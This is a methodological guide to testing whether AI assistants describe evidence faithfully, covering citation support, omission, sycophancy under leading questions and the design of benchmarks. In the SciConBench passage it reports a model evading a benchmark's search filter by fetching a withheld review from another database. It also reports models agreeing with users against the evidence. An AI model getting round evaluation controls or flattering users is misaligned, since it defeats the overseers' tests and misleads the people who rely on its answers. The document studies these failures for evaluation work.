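# How accurately AI assistants represent the evidence on a question, and how to test it

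## What it means for an assistant to represent the evidence accurately

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot or Perplexity, is a program that answers questions in ordinary prose. It runs on a language model, a system that developers train on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. People ask assistants about both disputed and well-documented matters, such as whether a treatment works, what set off a fall in share prices, or how many people an earthquake killed. The reply in effect describes the evidence base, meaning all the documents, data and studies that bear on the question, whichever answer they support. It can describe that evidence badly even when each sentence sounds right. Most readers would find this hard to notice, because people who already know the evidence have little reason to ask.

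### Where an answer comes from

Part of what an assistant writes comes from its model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which hold a compressed trace of the training text. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) call answering from the parameters alone the parametric approach. In the non-parametric approach, the system brings in outside documents when the question arrives. They count 126 non-parametric approaches to linking text with evidence and 25 parametric ones. The parametric approach is hard because parameters keep no list of sources. When a model cites a paper from training alone, it generates the title and authors as it generates any other words, and nothing in that process checks that the paper exists.

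A model's training data also end at some date, called the training cutoff, which varies a good deal among models from one company. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, the cutoff is July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's data sheet *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 for a model released on 1 September 2026, so even that model's newest training data were at least two months old at release. The sheet separately lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff", which is also June 2026 for this model. The reliable cutoff can be earlier than the training cutoff because people have written little about the latest months when the data end.

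A search can close the gap if the model runs one. According to Anthropic's developer document *Web search tool*, the model reads the question and either writes a search query or answers directly. If it writes a query, the system runs it and returns the results. The model may search several more times before writing a reply with citations. Google describes much the same sequence for Gemini, and Microsoft also lets the model decide whether to search, within the developer's settings. In Google's example, a user asks who won the 2024 European football championship. The model searches for "UEFA Euro 2024 winner", receives the results and writes two sentences. Machine-readable notes link characters 0 to 56 of the reply to an Al Jazeera page and characters 57 to 124 to a page from UEFA, the European football association. OpenAI's search tool returns the same type of citations.

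An assistant can miss evidence at several points along this path. The model may not search at all. According to Anthropic's document, Claude searches for recent events, prices and other changing facts, but answers directly on established facts and science fundamentals. A disputed question fits neither list well, since the user may be asking whether researchers have settled it. If the model does search, it may stop early. Anthropic gives one to three searches as typical for a single fact and ten or more for comparative research, and a developer can cap the number or limit the search to certain websites. In newer versions of the tool, the model also writes code that filters the results before they reach its context window (the text it can take in at once), and this code could remove a relevant page. A search can also fail, which leaves an error code in the record, or match nothing, which leaves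 an empty list, but neither outcome shows that no evidence exists. Deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations, should miss less because they open many pages and work for several minutes.

A system can add citations while the model writes or afterwards. In the first case, the model produces each sentence together with its citation marker. In the second, it drafts the answer, and a further pass attaches sources to the draft or checks the ones already there. (The terminology is inconsistent. *C²-Cite* (2026) uses "in-generation" for citing while writing, whereas Schreieder and colleagues use it for retrieving documents while writing.) The timing matters to a tester because a citation added afterwards may point to a page that played no part in producing the sentence, which came from training. Readers can use such a link to check the claim, but not to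 find out where it came from.

It is not very clear whether assistants cite better when they add citations while writing or afterwards. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on four datasets. Two library staff with experience of checking citations judged 100 answers for each method and dataset. Every claim was properly supported in 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations added during writing. The shares of answers with a citation that was invented or lay outside the reference collection were 37% and 41%, respectively. Almost all the methods ran on one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so these rates are weak evidence about current assistants.

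The automatic scores in the same paper are harder to use. On FEVER, a collection of claims for fact-checking, citing while writing scored 94% for "correctness", which the paper defines as the harmonic mean of citation precision and recall. Yet the answers contained only 27% of the reference citations. By the paper's definitions, that second figure is close to recall, and a recall of 27% would limit the harmonic mean to about 43%. The two scores presumably count different sets of claims. The gain from retrieval is large enough to be credible despite these doubts. On FEVER, retrieval raised the correctness of citing while writing from 27% to 77%.

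Grounding is the degree to which an answer is supported by the sources that the user supplied or the assistant found. Google uses the word for a feature, "Grounding with Google Search", and calls the output a grounded response. In that usage, "grounded" describes how the system made the answer. Someone still has to compare the answer with the retrieved pages to find out whether they support each sentence.

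### Truth, support and fair description

People who call an answer "accurate" may mean that its claims are true, that its sources support them, or that it describes the whole evidence base fairly. An answer can meet any one of these standards without meeting the others.

A claim can be supported by its cited source and still be false. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) describes a case from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, presented as fact that microscopic bees power computers and cited an April Fool's article. The citation was real and the article did contain the claim, so a checker who only compared the sentence with its source would have passed it.

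An invented herb, tarrowleaf, can illustrate all three. Eight trials have tested whether tarrowleaf tea prevents migraine. Seven, including all the large ones, found no benefit, and one small trial found fewer attacks. The tea does not work. A user asks three assistants whether it does.

- "In one trial, people who drank tarrowleaf tea had fewer migraine attacks," with a link to a gardening page. This is true, since the small trial did find that. The gardening page has nothing about migraine, and the user never learns of the other seven trials.
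- "Tarrowleaf tea prevents migraine," with a link to a press release about the small trial that makes exactly this claim. The source supports the sentence. The sentence is false, and the seven trials are missing again.
- "Seven of eight trials, including all the large ones, found no benefit and one small trial found some, so the evidence is against it. The largest trial enrolled 900 people," with a link to a review article that does not exist. The largest trial enrolled 600. The user comes away with a fair picture of the evidence, a wrong number and a dead link.

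The last reply fails on truth only if the test requires every claim to be right, and the tester has to decide whether it should. Sometimes the evidence itself is mistaken, and a faithful description of it leads to a false conclusion. No assistant could avoid this, and testers can rarely detect it at the time. A workable standard comes from Shao's definition of misinformation, which covers any content that contradicts the best available evidence, whatever the cause.

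Checking whether sources support the claims they are cited for does not test the choice of sources. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) reports an analysis by Yang of over 65,000 assistant responses, in which news citations were concentrated on a few outlets and leaned liberal. The selection could be lopsided even if every cited source supported its claim.

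Researchers have built far more tools to test whether an answer is true or supported by its sources than to test whether it describes the evidence fairly. Schreieder and colleagues sorted 300 metrics into seven dimensions, none of which is devoted to fair description of an evidence base. Attribution metrics test whether an answer can be traced to sources, and by definition they do not measure whether it is correct. Citation metrics test whether the answer cites the right evidence, and correctness has its own metrics. Parts of fair description fall under correctness, which includes the omission of key content from summaries, and under retrieval, which concerns whether the relevant documents reached the model.

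### Five errors to test for

A tester can break the problem down into five errors.

- Unsupported or fabricated citations: the answer cites a document that does not exist, or a real one that does not back the claim.
- False absence claims: the answer states that no evidence, source or coverage exists when it does.
- Dismissal of current sources: the assistant treats genuine sources from after its training cutoff as fictional, fake or mistaken, a fault also known as date disbelief.
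- Omission: the answer leaves out important parts of the evidence base.
- Misstated strength of evidence: the answer makes the evidence look stronger, weaker or more evenly divided than it is.

No single test catches all of these errors. An unsupported citation fails a citation check even when the claim is true. A false claim of absence distorts the evidence base, but a citation check will usually miss it because assistants seldom cite anything for an absence. Dismissal of current sources is similar, although the evidence may be in the assistant's own search results. Omission is the hardest error to detect from the answer alone, since every remaining sentence can be true and well sourced. Misstated strength often lies in a single word, such as "proves" where "suggests" would be accurate.

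### The BBC/EBU toolkit

The most detailed classification to hand comes from the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* by Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, which the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service broadcasters, published in October 2025. The toolkit grew out of a study described in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists at 22 broadcasters, across 18 countries and 14 languages, put news questions to four assistants (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity) and found a significant issue in 45% of the responses.

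The toolkit names four components of a good answer: accuracy, context, a clear line between opinion and fact, and sourcing. It then lists 38 "failure modes" in seven numbered sections and gives each mode a definition and one or two examples from the study. The table matches the sections to the five errors and gives the toolkit's own numbers in brackets.

| Section of the toolkit | Failure modes | Which of the five errors it covers |
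|---|---|---|
| 1. Accuracy | 8 | Unsupported citations (1.2); false absence claims, in part (1.8); dismissal of current sources, in part (1.3, 1.4); misstated strength (1.5, 1.6) |
| 2. Accuracy of direct quotes | 4 | Unsupported citations, where a source never contained the quoted words (2.1, 2.2) |
| 3. Providing context | 3 | Omission (3.1, 3.2); misstated strength (3.2) |
| 4. Distinguishing opinion from fact | 2 | Misstated strength, where an opinion appears as a fact (4.1) |
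| 5. Inappropriate or misleading editorialization | 1 | None directly |
| 6. Sourcing | 14 | Unsupported or fabricated citations (6.9, 6.11, 6.13), and claims with no source at all (6.1, 6.2); false absence claims (6.12); dismissal of current sources, in part (6.5) |
| 7. Operational issues | 6 | Misstated strength (7.6); dismissal of current sources, in part (7.5) |

The toolkit covers citations in by far the most detail. It distinguishes between a source that lacks the claim (6.9), a source whose content the answer distorts (1.2), and a web address that never existed (6.11). Omission also has a clear place. However, misstatements of how strong the evidence is are spread across five modes in four sections, so a tally by section would hide them. The five modes are false balance between opposing views, an over-confident tone, unproven causes, unjustified generalisations, and opinion presented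 as fact.

False claims of absence fit these modes only partly. Mode 6.12 applies when an assistant wrongly claims that a particular news organisation has published nothing on a topic, which suits a study by broadcasters of their own coverage, but it doesn't cover the broader claim that no studies or no evidence exist. Mode 1.8, faulty reasoning, can cover the related error of treating an outlet's lack of coverage of an event as a denial that it happened.

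The toolkit has no category for an assistant that rejects a genuine current source because of its date. The nearest categories cover only symptoms of this failure: a stale fact (1.3), a past event treated as still to come (1.4), an outdated source (6.5), and a reply that tells users they are confused (7.5). Testers who adopt the toolkit will have to add the category themselves.

The scheme's definition of accuracy covers both agreement with known facts and faithfulness to a cited source, so a single accuracy score mixes the two. The microscopic bees example would pass on one and fail on the other. One response can also show several failure modes at once, so adding up the modes counts faults, and that total can be much larger than the number of faulty answers.

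## Setting up a test: the record of evidence and the questions

To judge whether an answer omits or overstates evidence, testers need to know what evidence exists. They should therefore finish a reference record, a dated list of the evidence on the question, before they read any answers. Testers who build the list afterwards tend to look up what the assistant mentioned and miss what it left out.

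### Compiling the record

This section and later ones use an invented example, in which the question is whether playing recorded birdsong in offices reduces sick leave. By 30 June 2026, researchers had published 20 studies of it, all equally large and well run. Twelve found less sick leave in offices with birdsong, and eight found no effect.

Testers compiling this record from scratch would first fix the wording of the question, the kinds of document that count, and the closing date. The date matters because an evidence base changes. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) built a set of test questions called SciConBench from the work of Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews (studies that collect and weigh the research on a question by stated rules). They gathered 9,531 reviews as of 1 January 2026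 and discarded 424 that Cochrane had withdrawn. If an assistant with live search finds a study that came out after the closing date, testers should set the study aside rather than count it as an error.

The date of the evidence also affects what the test measures, because a model may answer from memory if the evidence is older than its training cutoff. Jung and colleagues therefore ran their main comparison on the 268 reviews that Cochrane had published after January 2025, the latest cutoff among the models they compared.

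The next step is to search several catalogues, since each one misses some studies, and to log the search terms. The overlap between two catalogues gives a rough estimate of how many studies are still missing. Suppose one catalogue returns 16 birdsong studies and another returns 15, with 12 in both. The first catalogue holds 12 of the second one's 15, or 80%, so if it holds 80% of all the studies, the total is 16 / 0.8 = 20. The two searches together have found 19, which suggests that one is missing. This estimate assumes that the catalogues pick up studies independently. Both probably cover the same well-known journals best, so the number missing is likely to be higher, and a third search should cover different sources, such as theses or work in other languages.

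Each item then needs a code for which way it points and how strong it is. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) has a good scheme to copy. Its annotators labelled each finding as higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. "Uncertain effect" means that reviewers analysed the data but could not reach a definite conclusion. "Insufficient data" means that no study had examined the matter or reported enough to analyse. The annotators also copied the reviewers' own grade of certainty, from high to very low, and left it blank where the reviewers gave none. "Uncertain effect" is easy to confuse with "no difference", for example by treating a study too small to detect an effect as if it had shown that there is none.

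Two people should code every item independently, and a third should settle their disagreements, because a mistake in the record will be counted against the assistant. Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, used GPT-4o to write questions and answers from Cochrane abstracts. They checked 100 of these by hand and found 86 fully consistent with the abstract and 6 partly correct. An assistant that made no mistakes would score around 90% against such an answer key. Experts also disagree. When two doctors working for Jung and colleagues labeled whether a review supported a statement, contradicted it or did neither, they agreed only 69% of the time. Testers should publish their own rate of agreement along with the record.

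### Choosing a starting point

Few testers start from nothing. They usually begin with a collection that someone else has made, and they inherit its gaps.

| Starting point | What it supplies | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic reviews | Studies that experts have already found and graded | Questions nobody has reviewed, recent work, and types of study that the review's rules exclude |
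| Expert panels | A judgement where studies are few or hard to compare | Minority views, which the wording of a consensus can hide |
| Official document collections | Primary records with dates and known origins | Whatever officials withheld or never wrote down, and accounts by outsiders |
| Fact-checks | Specific claims, each with a verdict and sources | True claims, and most of the evidence around the claim |

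Systematic reviews are the most convenient of these, but the filters that make them usable in a test also make the test easier. Polzak and colleagues started with 6,709 Cochrane publications and ended with 100 reviews, partly because they required every underlying study to have an abstract in PubMed, the main index of medical papers, and allowed at most 12 references per review. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) narrowed 82,233 reviews to 81, in part by dropping any paper whose conclusion a Gemini model rated as not reasonably following from the abstracts alone. Reviews that pass such filters presumably rest on smaller and tidier bodies of evidence than most.

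How well known a question is also affects accuracy. In Wang and Chen's study, GPT-5 answered without any sources and was right on 59% of questions from the least cited reviews, compared with 79% for reviews with more than 100 citations. A tester who picks well-known questions will therefore overestimate the assistant's accuracy.

Fact-checkers mostly write about false claims, so an assistant could get a nearly perfect score on a collection of fact-checks by calling every claim false. Adding true claims of similar style and difficulty prevents this.

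### When the testers disagree about the answer

The people compiling the record on a contested question may disagree about the answer but can still agree on what documents exist. For example, two engineers might dispute why a dam burst, with one blaming the design and the other blaming poor maintenance. Both can verify that an official inquiry blamed the design, that one member wrote a dissent blaming maintenance, and that inspectors reported cracks nine years before the dam burst. If an assistant states that nobody on the inquiry dissented, both engineers will mark it wrong, even though one finds the dissent unconvincing.

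The record should have separate columns for whether a document exists, what it concludes, and how much weight it deserves. The engineers need to agree only on the first two. Each side nominates documents before seeing any answers, and a nominated document is included if it meets the inclusion rule, whichever side it helps. Each engineer fills in their own weight column, and they score the answers once with each set of weights. If one assistant beats another under both sets, the ranking doesn't depend on which engineer is right about the dam. If the ranking flips, the testers should report that instead of averaging the two sets of scores.

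The method's weak spot is the inclusion rule. People who can't argue about the verdict may argue instead about whether a retired inspector's blog counts as evidence. It is better to have this argument before the test.

### Comparing models with systematic reviews

Where a systematic review exists, testers can compare a model's conclusion with the reviewers'. Polzak and colleagues did this with MedEvidence, a benchmark of 284 questions drawn from the findings of 100 reviews. The questions were about whether an outcome, such as stroke prevention, is higher, lower, or the same when comparing one treatment with another. The researchers gave 24 models the studies behind each review and asked them to choose one of five answers, including "uncertain effect". The most accurate model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of questions (95% interval 56 to 68%), and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%.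 The models were given the right studies, so their errors came from reading and weighing the evidence rather than finding it. They did worst when the correct answer was "uncertain effect", because they tended to choose a more definite answer.

DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every source agreed with the review and 41% of the time when none did, which the paper presents as a sign that models cannot be sceptical of weak studies. This result should be interpreted with care because DeepSeek V3 also labelled the sources. A source counted as "agreeing" if DeepSeek V3 picked the reviewers' answer after reading that source alone. Questions with full agreement are therefore the ones it could already answer from each study separately, so we would expect it to do well when given all the studies together. The other models showed a similar trend, which is better evidence, though their results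 rest on the same labels.

In *MedMeta*, Ha and colleagues used three judge models to score AI-written conclusions from 0 to 5 against those of published meta-analyses (reviews that pool the numbers from several studies). Gemini Flash 2.5 scored 2.10 when it had only the title of the meta-analysis. When it could retrieve abstracts, it scored 3.17, the best result of any model. The researchers then reversed the factual claims in every abstract. All the models wrote coherent conclusions from the false evidence, and their scores fell to about 1. An assistant can represent its sources accurately and still be wrong, so testers have to check what it retrieved as well as what it wrote.

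SciConBench comes closer to ordinary use because the models have to find the evidence themselves. Jung and colleagues split each answer and each Cochrane review's conclusion into single facts. They scored answers from 0 to 1 on a measure that combines correctness with coverage, the share of the review's facts that the answer conveys. Because an assistant could find the Cochrane review and copy it, the researchers built a "clean room" that removed Cochrane pages, and anything published after the review, from the search results. The best system, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.508 without the clean room and 0.337 with it. In a later run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got around the filter by recalling a review's identifier and requesting the text from another database, and the team had to patch the filter.

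These scores look very poor, partly because of the scoring method. A true statement that the review does not mention earns no credit, so an answer loses marks for correct background. But the reviews' own conclusions scored 0.95 on the same measure, so a good answer can still score well. The contradictions are harder to excuse. Depending on the system, between 45% and 84% of the systems' conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the review. Newer models do better. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 in the clean room, although it is recent enough that its training data may have included some of the 2025 reviews.

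### Wording the questions

Testers can ask about birdsong neutrally ("What does research show about birdsong in offices and sick leave?") or in a leading way ("Birdsong cuts sick leave, right?"). They can also use adversarial prompts, which push for a bad answer, as in the *BMJ Open* audit covered in a later section. Each wording gives a different error rate. Neutral questions measure how the assistant describes evidence to a user who hasn't stated a view. Leading questions also measure sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy.

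To isolate the effect of wording, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models the same abstracts of clinical trials with pairs of questions such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?". A judge model then recorded which way the evidence pointed according to each answer. The two answers agreed in 72.0% of pairs. When the researchers asked the positive question twice, the answers agreed 76.2% of the time. Wording therefore added about four points of disagreement to the roughly 24 that came from chance variation between runs. A tester who had not asked the same question twice would have attributed all 28 points to wording. The effect of wording grew to nearly eight points in longer conversations where the user kept pressing the same view. Replacing technical terms with plain language made no significant difference.

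*Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect. Its scripted users either accepted the medical evidence or opposed it, by promoting an unproven therapy or doubting a standard one. Across 1,272 conversations with 14 models, 5.1% of responses were unsafe when the user accepted the evidence and 14.4% when the user opposed it. However, the script ended with a request for promotional text, and such text featured in 105 of the 111 conversations with a critical failure. The score for accuracy about the evidence fell only from 2.80 to 2.68 out of 3. The study is therefore a better test of whether models will write misleading advertisements on request than of how they describe research.

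Small changes in phrasing can also matter. *SWAY* (2026) reports that Shaikh and colleagues found much more sycophancy when users made statements than when they asked questions, and still more when they wrote in the first person. "I think birdsong cuts sick leave" is therefore a harder test than "Does birdsong cut sick leave?". *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) points out that most studies measure sycophancy with a single flip rate, the share of answers that change under pressure from the user. This rate combines changes from right to wrong with changes from wrong to right, which testers can count separately if they have a reference record.

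### The same claim from a fact-checker and from a believer

Vykopal and colleagues applied this idea to assistants with web search in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*. They took 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, 20 on each of five topics: health, climate change, US politics, the Russia-Ukraine war and local issues. They asked each assistant about every claim in six ways, three as a fact-checker wanting to verify it and three as a believer wanting it confirmed, for 600 chats per assistant. They paraphrased the claims so that a search would be less likely to lead straight to the original fact-check.

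The credibility rate is the share of cited sources that come from credible websites, mostly according to ratings by Media Bias/Fact Check, which cover about 8,000 domains. The non-credibility rate is the share from websites with low ratings. Both rates leave out unrated sites. To measure groundedness, a model split each answer into single claims and checked them against the pages the assistant had cited. The groundedness score is the share of claims that any cited page supports, and credible groundedness counts only support from credible pages.

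| Assistant | Credibility rate | Non-credibility rate: fact-checker | Non-credibility rate: believer | Groundedness score | Credible groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 1.8% | 2.7% | 83% | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 1.9% | 2.2% | 85% | 75% |
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 86% | 81% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 74% | 72% |

Posing as a believer made little difference. The largest change, for GPT-4o, was less than one percentage point, and the confidence intervals overlap. Groundedness hardly changed for any assistant. The topic mattered more. On the Russia-Ukraine war, 4.6% of GPT-4o's rated sources were non-credible.

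Even when an assistant rarely cites disinformation, a chat is more likely to include some if it cites many sources. GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per chat, and 15% of its chats included at least one disinformation source. Perplexity cited about 6 per chat, and 3.5% of its chats included one. Whether to report the rate per source or the share of chats depends on whether the tester cares about the typical link or the typical conversation.

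The measures don't cover whether the assistant told the believer that the claim was false. An assistant could cite excellent sources and report them faithfully without contradicting the believer. On health questions, Qwen Chat's credible groundedness (81%) exceeds its overall groundedness (77%), which is impossible if both are shares of the same claims. The two were probably averaged over different sets of answers, so the gap between them is hard to interpret.

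### Search, product, language and repeated runs

Testers should decide whether to turn search on and, if they do, check the log to confirm that it ran. Search doesn't always improve scores. In tests by Jung and colleagues, access to search tools without the clean room raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.291 to 0.382, barely changed GPT-5.1's and lowered Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.239 to 0.213. Running the same questions with search off shows how much of a result comes from the model's memory.

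The product matters because the same brand name can cover different models and settings. Free and paid versions may differ in both, so a result from one may not hold for the other. Vykopal and colleagues used the ordinary web pages, as the public would, rather than the developer interface. GPT-5 switched automatically into a slower "thinking" mode in 58 of the 600 chats. Its credibility rate was 86% in those chats and 70% in the rest. The questions may also have differed between the two groups, but a tester who didn't record the mode would have missed the pattern. The log of every answer should include the date, plan, model name and mode.

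Much of this work leaves out differences between languages. Vykopal and colleagues tested only in English, even for local claims that circulate in other languages. If a test uses several languages, a speaker of each should check that the translated question is as neutral as the original, because a neutral phrase in English can become leading in translation. The record should also note the language of each document, since an assistant may search mainly in the language of the question.

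Finally, testers should ask each question more than once. Kouzy and colleagues submitted each prompt once, which is common, but a single run can't show whether an answer is typical of the model or unusually bad. Yun and colleagues found 76% agreement between identical runs, so the variation is worth measuring.

### How many questions

Repeated runs don't replace a wide range of questions. Suppose a tester collects 3,000 answers and finds errors in 45% of them, the same rate as in the broadcasters' study described earlier. If the answers are independent, the 95% margin of error is

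1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 3,000) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points.

Now suppose that the 3,000 answers come from 30 questions with 100 answers each. Some questions are harder than others, so answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how strongly they do so, from 0 (no more than answers to different questions) to 1 (always). With m answers per question, the sample is worth only

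effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

With ρ = 0.05 this is 3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.05) = 3,000 / 5.95, or about 504 answers. The margin becomes 1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 504), about 4.3 points.

More answers to the same 30 questions would barely reduce the margin. With 1,000 answers per question, 30,000 in all, it is still 4.0 points. If the tester instead spreads the original 3,000 answers over 300 questions, the margin falls to 2.1 points.

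A correlation ρ of 0.05 may also be far too low if the 100 answers are repeated runs on one assistant. If two runs agreed 76% of the time on whether the answer contained an error, ρ would be about 0.52, the effective sample about 57 answers and the margin about 13 points. This is a rough guide, because the 76% in the study by Yun and colleagues is for agreement on the direction of the evidence, not on errors. Testers can estimate ρ from a pilot with a few runs per question.

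Answers can also cluster by model. Kouzy and colleagues first estimated that going against the evidence multiplied the odds of an unsafe response by 3.14, with an interval from 2.07 to 4.78. When they accounted for similarities between conversations with the same model and adjusted for conversation format, the estimate barely changed (3.04), but the interval widened to 1.32 to 7.01. Its width doubled on the logarithmic scale used to calculate it, about as much as if they had removed three quarters of the conversations. Vykopal and colleagues' intervals are probably too narrow as well, because they used a formula for independent observations even though their 600 chats per assistant share 100 claims.

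## Checking that cited sources exist and support the answer

To check an answer's citations, testers need only the answer and the sources it cites, not the reference record. They split the answer into claims, pair each claim with its citations, check that each source exists and opens, find the relevant passage, and grade how far the passage supports the claim. Every step involves a choice, and some choices change the final score a lot.

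*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed the standard behind many of these tests, called attribution to identified sources. A source supports a sentence if an ordinary reader would agree that the sentence is true according to that source, whether or not the source is correct. Suppose a Wikipedia paragraph gives the musician George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his first solo album as November 1968. A reader would agree that, according to this paragraph, Harrison was 25 when the album came out, even though the paragraph doesn't give his age.

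The researchers also give a harder case, in which a source lists the lengths of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy. Testers should decide in advance how much arithmetic and background knowledge to allow.

### Splitting the answer into claims

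The simplest unit to check is the sentence. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) used it in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* because linguists have no clear definition of a claim. But one sentence can contain several claims. For example, an assistant might write, "Twelve of the 20 studies found less sick leave in offices with birdsong, and staff slept better," when the cited review supports only the first half. This scores zero out of one if counted as one sentence, but one out of two if counted as two claims.

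A test that counts fully supported sentences will give the same answers a lower score than a test that counts supported claims, and the gap grows with the number of claims per sentence. If sources support 80% of claims, and each claim is independent of the others, they fully support 64% of sentences with two claims (0.8²) and 51% of sentences with three (0.8³).

Each claim also has to make sense by itself. "It fell most in open-plan offices" should become "Sick leave fell most in open-plan offices with birdsong" before anyone compares it with a source. Rashkin and colleagues want the rewritten sentence to be clear to a reader who knows only when the assistant wrote it. "George Harrison was 25 years old" fails because the reader can't tell what year it refers to. The date of the answer matters for claims such as "the latest study found no effect", which may become false when a new study is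 published.

Rewriting an answer as separate claims can also introduce errors, so each claim has to keep its qualifiers. If "In one small study, birdsong halved sick leave" becomes "Birdsong halved sick leave," the tester marks the assistant down for something it never claimed.

Testers also have to decide which claims need a citation. Liu and colleagues counted every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", and left out little except remarks about the assistant itself and questions to the user. Under this rule, an answer with eight well-sourced findings and two uncited sentences of common knowledge scores 80%, but it would score 100% if the tester left out common knowledge. With the strict rule, testers at least don't have to agree on what is obvious.

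### Pairing claims with sources and opening the links

Liu and colleagues paired each sentence with the citations inside it. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, applied a wider rule, in which a citation at the end of a passage also covers the uncited sentences before it. People often cite this way, but the wider rule can count missing citations as wrong ones. Suppose only the last of three sentences about birdsong has a citation, and the source supports only that sentence. Liu and colleagues' rule would count the citation as correct and the first two sentences as uncited. The wider rule would pair the source with all three sentences and count two of those pairs as failures.

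The tester then opens each link and records what happens. The record should distinguish between "page not found", a paywall, a block on automated visitors and a timeout. Onweller and colleagues scored all of them as zero, so a genuine article behind a paywall counted as a failed link. A link can also open the wrong page. In *Evaluating the Efficacy of ChatGPT as a Patient Education Tool*, a small study of questions about prostate cancer, some links led only to an organisation's home page.

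Blocks on automated visitors are a large practical problem. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, tried to download 396,670 cited web addresses and retrieved 231,105, or 58%. Failures were most common on forums and blogs, where bot protection stopped the program. Counting every failed download as a dead link would have made 42% of the addresses appear dead. A person with an ordinary browser should retry at least a sample of the failures. Saving a copy of each page on the day of the test also helps, since the page may change before anyone disputes the grade.

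### Grading the support

For each pair, the tester finds the passage relevant to the claim and copies it next to the grade. Liu and colleagues asked their annotators for the smallest set of sentences that justified the judgement. This takes time, but it lets a second person check a grade without reading the whole source. If the tester finds nothing relevant, they should note how much of the document they searched.

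Software that checks citations may receive only part of a source. In *Cited but Not Verified*, the program that judged whether a source was on topic received at most 5,000 characters of it, or roughly 800 words. If the program that checked the facts had the same limit, it would have marked claims as unsupported whenever the evidence came later in the source.

Four grades cover most cases. The last two examples come from the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*.

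- Full support: the source backs everything in the claim.
- Partial support: the source backs some of the claim. For example, an answer says that sick leave fell by a tenth in a study of 400 staff, and the source gives the fall but not the number of staff.
- No support: the source does not contain the claim. ChatGPT named Shropshire and parts of Dorset as places where farmers had to keep poultry indoors because of bird flu, and cited a BBC article that contained no such statement.
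- Contradicted: the source conflicts with the claim. In May 2025, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope, although its cited source had the correct information that Francis had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him.

Liu and colleagues had no separate grade for contradiction, so their annotators recorded it as partial support or no support. A separate grade is more useful because a contradiction shows that the assistant had the right information available and misreported it, whereas an irrelevant source only leaves the claim unproven.

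When a claim has several citations, testers should grade them together as well as individually, because two sources can each support half of the claim.

### Calculating recall and precision

The usual formulas come from Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, who built a benchmark called ALCE. Citation recall shows how much of the answer has proper support, and citation precision shows how many of the citations are useful:

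citation recall = claims that their citations, taken together, fully support / all claims

citation precision = citations that help to support a fully supported claim / all citations

To decide whether a citation helps, Gao and colleagues first check that the claim has full support. They then call a citation irrelevant if it can't support the claim alone and the claim's other citations still support the claim without it. They accept an extra source that supports the whole claim, since writers often cite more than one source for an important point. ALCE makes these decisions using a model trained to judge whether one text implies another, and such models make mistakes, as the next section explains.

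In ALCE, the model cites 100-word passages from a fixed collection, so testers have no dead links to deal with. A test of ordinary assistants needs a third score:

valid links = citations whose link opens / all citations

Suppose an assistant's answer about birdsong contains 10 claims and 12 citations.

| Claims | Citations | What the tester finds | Claims fully supported | Citations that help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
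| 1 to 4 | 4 (one each) | Each source supports its claim | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | One source covers the twelve studies that found less sick leave and the other covers the eight that found no effect. The claim needs both | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | Either source would be enough | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 | The source supports part of the claim | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | One source contradicts the claim and the other is off topic | 0 | 0 |
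| 9 | 1 | The link is dead | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | The claim has no citation | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 11 links open | 6 | 8 |

The share of valid links is 11 / 12 = 92%, precision is 8 / 12 = 67%, and recall is 6 / 10 = 60%. Advertising the share of valid links would therefore make a product sound better than advertising its recall. If the tester excluded the dead link, precision would rise to 8 / 11 = 73%, so a report should state how it treats dead links. Liu and colleagues also use the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 63% here.

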